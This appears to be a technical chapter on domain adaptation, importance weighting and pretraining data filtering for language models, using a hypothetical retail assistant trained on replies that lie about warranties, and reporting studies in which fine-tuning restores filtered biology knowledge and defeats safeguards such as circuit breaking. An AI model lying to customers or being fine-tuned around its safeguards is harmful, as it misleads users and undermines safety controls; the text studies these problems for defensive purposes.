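The joint error term in the classic domain adaptation bound is small if a single rule does well on both the source and target distributions. The learner in this setting has no target labels, so it can't measure this term. Most of the later bounds collected in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) also contain a similar term.

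To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the smallest joint error. $h$ can be wrong on the target only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

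### Two targets with the same inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses an example to show when reweighting works. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Each rule in $H$ has a threshold $t$ and gives label 1 to inputs below $t$ and label 0 to the rest. The source is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the target is uniform on $[1-e,1]$ for some small $e$. With $e=0.1$, all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. In both source and target, the correct label is then 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for all other inputs.

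No threshold fits the whole source. A threshold of 0.7 is wrong only above 0.9, so its source error is 0.1. A threshold of 1 is wrong between 0.7 and 0.9, so its source error is 0.2. A learner that minimizes the source error therefore chooses 0.7 and gets every target input wrong.

Half the divergence is 0.9, because the thresholds 0.9 and 1 disagree on all the target inputs but on only 10% of the source inputs. The joint error is 0.2, which a threshold of 1 achieves. The bound for the learner's rule is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

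Reweighting solves the problem. The importance weight is 10 for source inputs above 0.9 and 0 for all others. Out of 1,000 source examples, about 100 keep any weight, and all of them have label 1. The learner then chooses a threshold close to 1, and its target error approaches zero as the samples grow. However, reweighting reduces the effective sample size.

Suppose instead that the correct label on the target is 0 and the source is unchanged. The reweighted data are still the same 100 examples with label 1, so the learner again chooses a threshold close to 1 and now gets nearly every target input wrong. Ordinary training again gives a threshold of 0.7, which is now right on the whole target.

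| Correct label on the target | Joint error | Bound for ordinary training | Target error, ordinary training | Target error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | near 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | near 1 |

The learner has the same labelled source examples and the same unlabelled target inputs in both cases, so no method of computing weights from those data can be right in both.

When the correct label is 0, reweighting needs examples of inputs above 0.9 with label 0. The source has none, so their importance weight would be infinite. Ordinary training succeeds only because a threshold rule that has switched to 0 at 0.7 can't switch back. A learner whose rules have two thresholds can fit the source perfectly with label 1, then 0, then 1 again, and get the whole target wrong. So for inputs the source doesn't cover, the result depends on which rules are available to the learner.

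The two-threshold learner would also have solved the original problem without weights. Given enough data, weighting the inputs matters only if the learner can't fit the whole source and has to be wrong somewhere. A large network can often fit it, so it has less to gain from weighting than a simple classifier does.

### Prompts as inputs and responses as labels

For a language model, the prompt $x$ takes the place of the input and the response $y$ takes the place of the label. The importance weight of a pair then splits into two factors, as in the decomposition that Kouw and Loog (2018) set out for classifiers in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*:

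$$\frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\times\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}.$$

If only the prompts change, which is called covariate shift, the second factor is 1. Kouw and Loog illustrate this with a survey about overcrowding taken on a city's main square, where residents of the crowded centre are overrepresented. Giving more weight to the few respondents from the outskirts corrects the result, because each person's answer stays the same.

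If the prompts stay the same but the desired responses change, the first factor is 1. Kouw and Loog call this concept shift. In their example, a system learns to predict which flu patients will have complications, and then the definition of a complication changes.

Suppose 10% of the retailer's recorded conversations are about phones and 90% are about laptops, but it expects equal numbers of each in future. The prompt weights are then 5 for phones and 0.56 for laptops. If the recorded replies are honest 30% of the time on both subjects, a model that fits the weighted data will learn more about phones but will still be honest 30% of the time on each subject.

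Alignment usually requires changing the response. The customer asks the same question about the warranty, but the developer wants a different answer, so the weights must depend on the response as well as the prompt. Giving every honest reply the same weight isn't enough. A weight of 3 for honest replies and 0.14 for the rest brings the honest share to 90% on the warranty question, but only to 70% on the question about security updates, where 10% of the recorded replies are honest. Reaching 90% there takes weights of 9 and 0.11.

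The divergence between the prompts doesn't measure this kind of change. Suppose the only two rules are "always honest" and "always lie", and the source and target prompts are identical, so half the divergence is 0. "Always lie" has a source error of 0.3 and a target error of 0.9. The joint error is 0.8, because "always honest" is wrong on 70% of the source and 10% of the target. The entire difficulty is in the joint error, which the developer can't estimate from a log of customers' questions. A close match between the training and deployment prompts is therefore no evidence that the responses are right.

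Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, use a measure that does capture it. Their labelled discrepancy is the largest amount by which any model's target loss exceeds its source loss. In the example it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, whereas the version without labels is zero. Computing it requires responses from both distributions, so they consider a developer who has a large source dataset and a moderate number of target examples, such as honest replies written by the retailer's staff. If the source data carry a share $\bar q$ of the total training weight, a model's target loss can exceed its weighted training loss by about $\bar q$ times the labelled discrepancy, plus terms for the complexity of the model and the size of the sample. With equal weight on the recordings and the staff's replies, the discrepancy term is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound,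 so a tighter analysis could not remove this term.

The recordings stop being useful once there are enough target examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues calculated which mixture of source and target examples minimizes their bound. The best mixture depends on the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It also depends on $A$, the sum of half the divergence, the joint error and a correction for sampling. Once the number of target examples exceeds roughly the VC dimension divided by $A^2$, the best weight for the source data is zero. For a VC dimension of 1,000, this threshold is about 4,000 target examples if $A=0.5$ and 100,000 if $A=0.1$.

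According to Kouw and Loog, a learner can't adapt to concept shift without labelled target data. For a language model, the missing information about $p_T(y\mid x)$ has to come from outside the source data, for example from demonstrations or judges' comparisons of responses.

### What no learner can do

Three conditions might make adaptation possible: a small divergence between the inputs, a small joint error, and covariate shift, meaning that the correct label of each input is the same in both distributions. The first two together are sufficient if $H$ has a limited VC dimension and there are enough labelled source examples. The learner can then find a rule with close to the lowest possible source error, and the bound implies that its target error is also low. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either of the other two conditions, whatever algorithm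 the learner uses.

An example with 2,000 evenly spaced points on the interval shows why the joint error matters. The source is the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target is the even-numbered points. Any interval contains almost the same share of the source points as of the target points, so half the divergence is only about 0.001. Covariate shift holds automatically because no point belongs to both distributions. But the target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the learner's data would be the same in either case. Whatever rule it chooses, its target error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

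A similar construction shows that the divergence matters. It keeps the interval example with the target above 0.9 but fills that region with alternating source and target points. Covariate shift then holds and the joint error is small whether the target labels are 0 or 1, but the learner again can't tell which labels the target has. In both theorems, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling gives a target error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

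These constructions keep the source and target points apart, so it might seem that enough overlap would solve the problem. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, measures overlap by the weight ratio $C$, the smallest value of an input's source probability divided by its target probability. Under covariate shift, every rule satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\le\frac{\mathrm{err}_S(h)}{C}.$$

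If every target input is at least a tenth as likely in the source, a source error of 0.1% guarantees a target error of at most 1%, without target data or weights. In the interval example with the same labels throughout, $C$ is also 0.1, but the best threshold has a source error of 10%, so the guarantee is only that the target error is at most 100%. Ben-David points out that the result can become meaningless when the source error can't get close to zero, for example because the labels are partly random, as responses to a prompt nearly always are.

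Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that adaptation can be hard even with a lot of overlap. Their theorem assumes covariate shift, a weight ratio of at least 1/2 and a divergence of zero. The learner also knows that the target labels are either all 0 or all 1, so one labelled target example would settle the matter. Without it, a learner that wants an error of at most $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ needs at least

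$$\sqrt{\big(1-2(\epsilon+\delta)\big)\,|X|}$$

source and target examples in total, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs and $\epsilon+\delta$ is less than 1/2. The following case meets the assumptions. The source is uniform over all inputs, half of which have label 0 and half label 1, in no discernible pattern. The target is uniform over one of the halves. To find out which, the learner needs a target input that also occurs among its labelled source examples, and in a large domain such coincidences are rare.

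This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a small divergence and a small joint error are sufficient. Here one rule is perfect on the target but wrong on half the source, so the joint error is large.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, the formula requires about $8\times10^{49}$ examples. Any useful guarantee for language must therefore assume that similar prompts should get similar responses.

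Ben-David describes a guarantee that applies when inputs close to each other usually have the same label. The learner can then give each target input the label of its nearest source example. The error from having too few examples shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of source examples and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With 10 dimensions, halving this error takes 2,048 times as much data. Language models represent text in thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee has no practical value for them unless the relevant differences between prompts can be captured in far fewer dimensions.

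Unlabelled target inputs can help too. Ben-David and Urner analysed a method that in effect filters the source data. It divides the input space into small boxes, discards every source example in a box with no target input, and trains on the rest. If nearby inputs have the same label and the source isn't too sparse where the target is dense, this works with a labelled source sample of ordinary size, though the number of unlabelled target inputs may have to be very large. The retailer could do something similar by collecting real customer questions and dropping the recordings that resemble none of them. The remaining data would suit its customers better but would still contain the recorded lies about warranties.

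### How far the theory applies to language models

The bound is a worst-case result, so a large value doesn't predict failure. In the interval example, the bound for ordinary training was 1.1 when the target label was 0, but the actual error was zero. The impossibility theorems have the same limitation, because they prove that every learner fails on some labelling, which may be very different from the one a developer cares about.

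Large models also make the bound almost useless as a calculation. The divergence depends on how finely the rules in $H$ can distinguish inputs. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with source and target samples that a linear classifier can't separate and a nonlinear one can, so that the same data have a low divergence in one case and a high one in the other. A language model could probably tell most collections of prompts apart by small differences in style, which would put half the divergence close to 1. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled inputs of each kind also adds a sampling term to the bound, which for a VC dimension $V$ is

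$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Threshold rules have $V=1$, so with 10,000 inputs of each kind and 95% confidence, the term is about 0.2. When $V$ is one billion, bringing the term below 1 takes about 900 billion inputs of each kind.

The loss function also differs. In the original bound, the loss depends only on whether each label is right or wrong. A later version covers other losses, but Redko and colleagues note that these must be bounded, be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality. A language model's log-probability loss is neither bounded nor symmetric. Some related results for learning from several sources do cover this type of loss.

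A more important difference is the information the learner starts with. In the impossibility theorems, it has only $H$ and the stated conditions to favour one labelling over another. If every warranty conversation in the data is honest, a model that is honest about everything fits them perfectly, and so does a model that is honest about warranties and lies about insurance. Under the theorems, the two are equally plausible. But pretraining makes some ways of extending a pattern much easier for a network to learn than others. The local discrepancy used by Awasthi and colleagues can reflect part of this, because it compares only the models in a chosen subset of $H$. If the subset contains the models that fine-tuning is likely to reach, the discrepancy may be much smaller.

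But such a preference can also lead to the wrong generalization. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on identical conversations about cheese, and the models generalized differently because they had first been trained on different documents. Whether a model extends honesty from warranties to insurance therefore has to be tested by experiment, as the section on synthetic data discusses. Ben-David listed as an open question which assumptions make sense in practice.

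A finite weight can't add a prompt-response pair that the source never produces, and prompts without responses contain no information about which responses the developer wants. Neither conclusion depends on the bounds, so both hold for models of any size.

A developer who can label even a few target examples can measure the target error directly, which is simpler than using any of these bounds. If the retailer's staff check the assistant's replies to 200 randomly chosen customer questions, the error rate they find will be within 7 percentage points of the true rate with a probability of about 95% or more, however large the model is. The questions must not have been used in training, and the estimate covers only the kinds of questions customers were asking when the sample was drawn.

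## When do the weights become too large to use?

A source can cover every response that the target needs and still be nearly useless, because a few examples may carry most of the weight. Among 1,000 sampled replies about security updates, about ten mention a competing phone, each with a weight of 25.9. If the sample contained five or fifteen such replies, as it could well do, the trained assistant would mention the competitor about 15% or 34% of the time, respectively, instead of the intended 26%.

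### How weights affect an average

Write $w$ for the importance weight $p_T/p_S$. For any quantity $L$, such as a model's loss on an example, the weighted average over the source is

$$\mathbb{E}_S[wL]=\sum_{y:\,p_S(y)>0}p_S(y)\,\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}\,L(y)=\sum_{y:\,p_S(y)>0}p_T(y)\,L(y).$$

If the source can produce everything the target can, this sum equals the target average, so the estimate is unbiased. But if the assistant admits to its instructions in 5% of the target's replies, and the source contains none of them, the sum leaves out that 5% and the weights average 0.95 instead of 1.

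With $m$ independent examples, the variance of the weighted average is

$$\frac1m\Big(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2L^2]-\mathbb{E}_T[L]^2\Big),$$

so it depends on the squares of the weights. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, express the mean squared weight as

$$\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=\sum_y\frac{p_T(y)^2}{p_S(y)}=e^{D_2(p_T\|p_S)}.$$

Here $D_2$ is the second-order Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average log weight over the target, while $D_2$ is the log of the average weight over the target, so large weights affect $D_2$ much more.

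Dividing the number of examples by the mean squared weight gives the effective sample size. For an actual dataset, the usual estimate is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. For the three replies about security updates, the mean squared weight is

$$0.90\times0.47^2+0.09\times3.50^2+0.01\times25.9^2\approx0.2+1.1+6.7=8.0,$$

so 10,000 sampled replies are worth about 1,250 unweighted ones. The rarest reply accounts for 84% of the total. If the developer keeps only that reply, its weight is 100, the mean squared weight is also 100, and the 10,000 samples are worth 100.

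### Removing common text and promoting rare text

A filter that keeps a share $c$ of the data gives each kept example a weight of $1/c$, and the mean squared weight is also $1/c$. Removing 10% of a corpus therefore raises the remaining weights only to 1.11. The effective sample size is the number of examples left.

| Change to the data | Weights | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
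|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of the corpus | 0 and 1.11 | 1.11 | 9,000 |
| Reduce one kind of text from 10% to 1% | 0.1 and 1.1 | 1.09 | 9,170 |
| Raise one kind of text from 1% to 10% | 10 and 0.91 | 1.82 | 5,500 |
| Raise honest warranty replies from 30% to 90% | 3 and 0.14 | 2.71 | 3,680 |
| Raise one kind of text from 1% to 50% | 50 and 0.51 | 25.3 | 400 |

Making a kind of text ten times rarer reduces the effective sample by 8%, while making a kind ten times more common reduces it by 45%. The second loss is larger because the extra weight is concentrated on a small amount of text instead of being spread thinly over the rest of the data. Reweighting is therefore better suited to suppressing a fault that affects a small part of the data than to teaching a behaviour that the data rarely show.

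### What the learning bounds guarantee

A developer also needs to know how far the weighted training loss can be from the true target loss. Cortes and colleagues answer this for a loss between 0 and 1, a finite set $H$ of models and weights no larger than $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R_T(h)\le\hat R_w(h)+\frac{2M\big(\log|H|+\log\frac1\delta\big)}{3m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,e^{D_2(p_T\|p_S)}\big(\log|H|+\log\frac1\delta\big)}{m}},$$

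where $R_T$ is the target loss and $\hat R_w$ is the weighted loss on $m$ source examples. The largest weight is divided by $m$, so its effect fades quickly as the data grow. The mean squared weight matters for longer because it is under the square root. With 10,000 replies about security updates, 1,000 candidate models and 95% confidence, the two extra terms add up to 0.14. For unweighted data drawn from the target, they would add up to 0.045.

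The dependence on the mean squared weight is unavoidable. If $H$ contains a model that is always wrong, and $m$ is large enough relative to the weights, the weighted and true losses of some model differ by at least $\sqrt{(e^{D_2}-1)/(4m)}$ with a small but fixed probability.

Weights often have no upper limit. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) illustrates this with two nearly identical bell curves, which have the same width and centres 0.05 apart. The ratio between them grows without limit far out in the tail, but the mean squared weight is only about 1.0025 because such extreme values almost never occur. In the original paper, Cortes and colleagues prove that a finite mean squared weight is enough for learning, although their bound then shrinks as $m^{-3/8}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times.

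When the target is much wider than the source, even the mean squared weight is infinite. For bell curves, this happens when the source's standard deviation is at most 71% of the target's. In one experiment, Cortes and colleagues trained a classifier with correct weights. When the source's standard deviation was 30% of the target's, the classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. When it was 75%, the classifier learned fairly quickly. If the source's standard deviation is 10% of the target's, the most extreme example in a sample of $m$ has a weight on the order of $m^{0.99}$, so one example can outweigh most of the others combined.

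Some guarantees can hold even when the mean squared weight is infinite. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) proves bounds that need only a finite average of the weighted loss raised to some power above 1. But *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) shows that this power may have to be very close to 1. For the bell curves with a 10% ratio, the average of $w^\alpha$ is already infinite at $\alpha=1.011$.

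### Why long responses make it worse

Suppose each token's target probability is 1.1 or 0.9 times its source probability, with both cases equally common in the source. The mean squared weight of a token is then (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01, which is almost harmless. But a response's weight is the product of its token weights, and if these are independent, their mean squares multiply too. The mean squared weight is therefore 2.7 for a response of 100 tokens and $1.01^{1000}\approx21{,}000$ for one of 1,000 tokens. At the longer length, 10,000 weighted responses are worth less than one unweighted response.

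That figure overstates the problem for many purposes. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a sample of about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\|p_S)}$ is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate if the log weights cluster around their mean. One of their examples, about coin flips, has the same mathematics as the tokens above. The KL divergence is 0.005 per token and 5 for the whole response, so the threshold is $e^5\approx150$ samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that the full theorem also accounts for the spread of the log weights. Here that spread could raise the requirement to a few thousand samples.

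*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ never exceeds the mean squared weight and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses the KL divergence to define an alternative effective sample size, which is about 4,000 instead of 1,250 for 10,000 replies about security updates. But both effective sample sizes shrink exponentially with response length. For responses of 10,000 tokens, even the KL threshold is about $6\times10^{21}$ samples.

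The measured weights may not reveal the problem. In a sample of 50 replies about security updates, there is a 61% chance that none mentions the competitor. If none does, the effective sample size estimated from the weights is about 21, but the true figure is about 6. For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using a sample's measured variance to decide whether the sample is large enough.

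The length calculation applies when source and target differ slightly at every token, as they may when another model wrote the data. The reward-based weights $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ don't have to grow with response length, because each depends on one score for the whole response. With scores between 0 and 2 and $\beta=0.5$, no weight can exceed 55 at any length.

### Ways to reduce the weights

Clipping lowers every weight above a limit to that limit. If the developer clips the weights for security updates at 10, only the weights of the replies that mention the competitor change, but the resulting policy changes for all three replies. The developer could instead give all examples that share a feature the same weight, such as 5.7 for both honest replies.

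| Weights | Lie | Correct date | Date and competitor | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 1,250 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.507 | 0.374 | 0.119 | 3,070 |
| One weight for all honest replies | 0.426 | 0.516 | 0.057 | 2,860 |

Clipping and weighting by honesty improve the effective sample size by similar amounts. Clipping makes the assistant lie more often than intended. Weighting by honesty keeps the intended share of lies but loses most of the replies that mention the competitor. It is the better choice for a developer who cares mainly about deception, if the honesty labels are accurate.

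Clipping is still common. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) limits each token's weight to 10 and distributes the excess among the other tokens to keep the total weight the same. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. Their alternative sorts the examples by weight, divides them into groups and gives each example its group's average weight. The number of groups controls the strength of the weighting, from none with a single group to full weighting with one example per group. They chose this number by testing on held-out data, and the classifier learned faster than with the exact weights.

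Self-normalizing divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which is convenient when the developer knows the weights only up to a constant, as with $e^{r/\beta}$ before dividing by $Z$. It introduces a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. With a single sample, the normalized weight is always 1, so on average the result is the source distribution. Normalizing doesn't stop a few examples from dominating either. Chatterjee and Diaconis find essentially the same threshold of $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ samples for normalized weights.

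In pretraining, developers mostly use domain weights, which are easy to estimate because each one averages over a lot of text. But these weights leave the mix of text within each domain unchanged, including its share of lies.

A domain weight can also require more text than exists. *XDoGE* (2025), a method for balancing languages in training data, therefore samples the text of underrepresented languages several times. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating an example has the same effect as multiplying its loss if every update uses the whole dataset, but shows that the two differ when each update uses a small random batch, as in practice. Repetition makes the updates less noisy and training faster, but it increases the risk that the model memorizes the repeated text. The paper's method, Cooldown, therefore repeats rare languages heavily at first and less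 later.

### Selecting data by influence

A developer can also avoid probability ratios and ask which examples would improve the model most. Suppose the retailer's staff have written a few hundred honest replies. A training step of size $\eta$ on an example $z$ changes the loss on those replies by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}\cdot\nabla \ell_z,$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on $z$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also makes the staff's replies more probable. TracIn, a method for estimating influence, adds up such products over a training run. The developer then keeps the examples with the highest scores or gives them more weight.

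*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tests such scores on a small GPT-2 model trained on 232,585 passages from Wikipedia. For each test passage, it finds the 128 training passages with the highest scores, trains the finished model on them for one more step, and measures how much more probable the test passage becomes. The increase was larger when the method learned which of the model's parameters should count most in the scores.

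Influence scores don't reproduce the target distribution. An insurer's list of exclusions might score highly because it helps the model predict honest replies about warranties, even though the assistant should never write such a list. The scores also depend on the current model and the small set of target examples, so a useful document may score poorly only because the staff wrote nothing similar. According to *DataFlex* (2026), calculating a separate signal for each example takes more computation as models and datasets grow. The paper also describes a less computationally demanding method, which compares numerical representations of the training examples with those of a small set of target examples.

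### Errors in the estimated ratios

The calculations so far assume that the weights are correct. A developer usually estimates them by training a classifier to distinguish target examples from source examples. With equal numbers of both, the weight is the classifier's probability for "target" divided by its probability for "source". A small error in these probabilities changes the weight far more for examples that already dominate training. If the classifier gives a target probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50, the weight rises from 1 to 1.04, but if it gives 0.97 instead of 0.96, the weight rises from 24 to 32.

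Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) show in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* that if no weight exceeds $M$, the mean squared error of the weights is at most $(M+1)^4$ times that of the classifier's probabilities. If those probabilities are typically off by 1 percentage point, the typical error in the weights could be as high as 7.2 when the largest weight is 25.9, but at most 1.2 when it is 10. Clipping the weights can therefore reduce estimation error as well as variance.

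If good weights are out of reach, the developer can leave the data unweighted. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, bound the result when the correct answers are the same in both distributions. For a loss between 0 and 1, one version of their bound is

$$R_T(h)\le\sqrt{e^{D_2(p_T\|p_S)}\,R_S(h)}.$$

With a mean squared weight of 8, a source loss of 1% guarantees a target loss of at most 28%, and a source loss of 0.01% guarantees at most 2.8%. This bound is provably close to the best possible.

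### When a network fits all its data

Weights may end up having no effect on a network that can fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios it had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, close to the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

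Fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases produced the same pattern. But the effect of the weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. Penalizing large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. Removing examples of one class did change the networks' predictions, even when the loss was weighted to compensate.

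Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the loss function. Once a classifier gets every example right, it can keep lowering the usual loss by becoming more confident. Let $z$ be its margin, a measure of how confidently it gives the right answer. For large margins the loss is roughly $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ changes this to

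$$we^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log w)}.$$

If the loss falls exponentially with the margin $z$, a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by about 5.5, which becomes negligible as margins grow. If the loss instead falls as $1/z$, the same weight has the effect of dividing the margin by 256, which matters however large the margin is. Losses of this second kind improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss.

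Changing the weights during training doesn't avoid the problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that large models trained this way still end up close to models trained without weighting, and that a small penalty on the parameters doesn't help. But *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that good weights can still improve results when training stops after a limited number of steps.

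Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help early in training. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. The weights changed the order of learning, but the final result stayed the same in the paper's mathematical model. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) similarly reports that weighting the digits of the coordinates helped a model learn where to click on a screen when training was short, but that the benefit faded as training grew longer.

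For language models, the effect of the weights depends on whether the data contain conflicting responses to the same prompt. If a prompt appears with both a lie and an honest reply, no model can give both a probability of 1, so the weights still determine the balance. But a fine-tuning dataset often has only one response per prompt. After enough passes, a large model could learn to reproduce each response almost perfectly, including a lie with a weight of 0.14. Similarly, when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their photographs the wrong label, the network fitted those too, and the weights still made little difference. For long fine-tuning runs, deleting the lies is therefore safer than giving them a small weight.

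Pretraining is less vulnerable to large weights because the model cannot fit all of its text. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for every token of mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Because mathematics was only an eighth of the data, doubling its weight reduces the effective sample size by only about 8%. Larger weights raised the mathematics score further but eventually lowered the knowledge score.

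## What does filtering out unwanted text achieve?

Filtering out a tenth of a corpus hardly reduces the effective sample size. Filters have worked much better at removing knowledge than at removing dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way. For example, the sales assistant can't recite a competitor's confidential price list if the list wasn't in its training data. A disposition, such as lying to close a sale, rarely depends on any particular document.

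### Removing knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch without text on dual-use biology, research that could help both medicine and bioweapons. Their filter first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's project summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. A small classifier then judged the content of documents with two or more of these terms. Over 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so it needed less than 1% of the computation that training took.

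The strictest filter used no classifier and removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the blocklist flagged. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained on some documents twice to reach the same total as the unfiltered model.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version and did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

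The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology text for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining; those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a network's internal activity on dangerous topics, failed quickly even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores. The revised *Deep Ignorance* (2026) reports the same main results.

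O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be harder than running more steps, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

A filter also can't stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together. The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage for a company that keeps control of its model, because the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. Similarly, a sales assistant that never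 saw a price list in training could still quote one that a customer pastes into the conversation.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, while its useful abilities remained.

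Filters can also target parts of a document. GPT-2 learned some French from sentences quoted in its English training documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, a placeholder also replaced them in the input.

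The placeholder version was the most effective. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computation. Filtering tokens also did less damage to knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Both methods became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models, though 1.8 billion is still small.

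### How much a filter misses

Suppose 10% of a 500-billion-token corpus is unwanted, and a filter removes 95% of the unwanted text and nothing else. The unwanted share falls from 10% to about 0.55%, but 2.5 billion unwanted tokens remain, which is eight times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore the biology knowledge. A model probably learns less per token from scattered leftovers than from a concentrated collection of research papers, but a large model may not need many examples.

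Catching more unwanted text means deleting more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of what it flags is unwanted. At those rates, a filter would leave 1 billion unwanted tokens in the example above and delete about 62 billion harmless ones.

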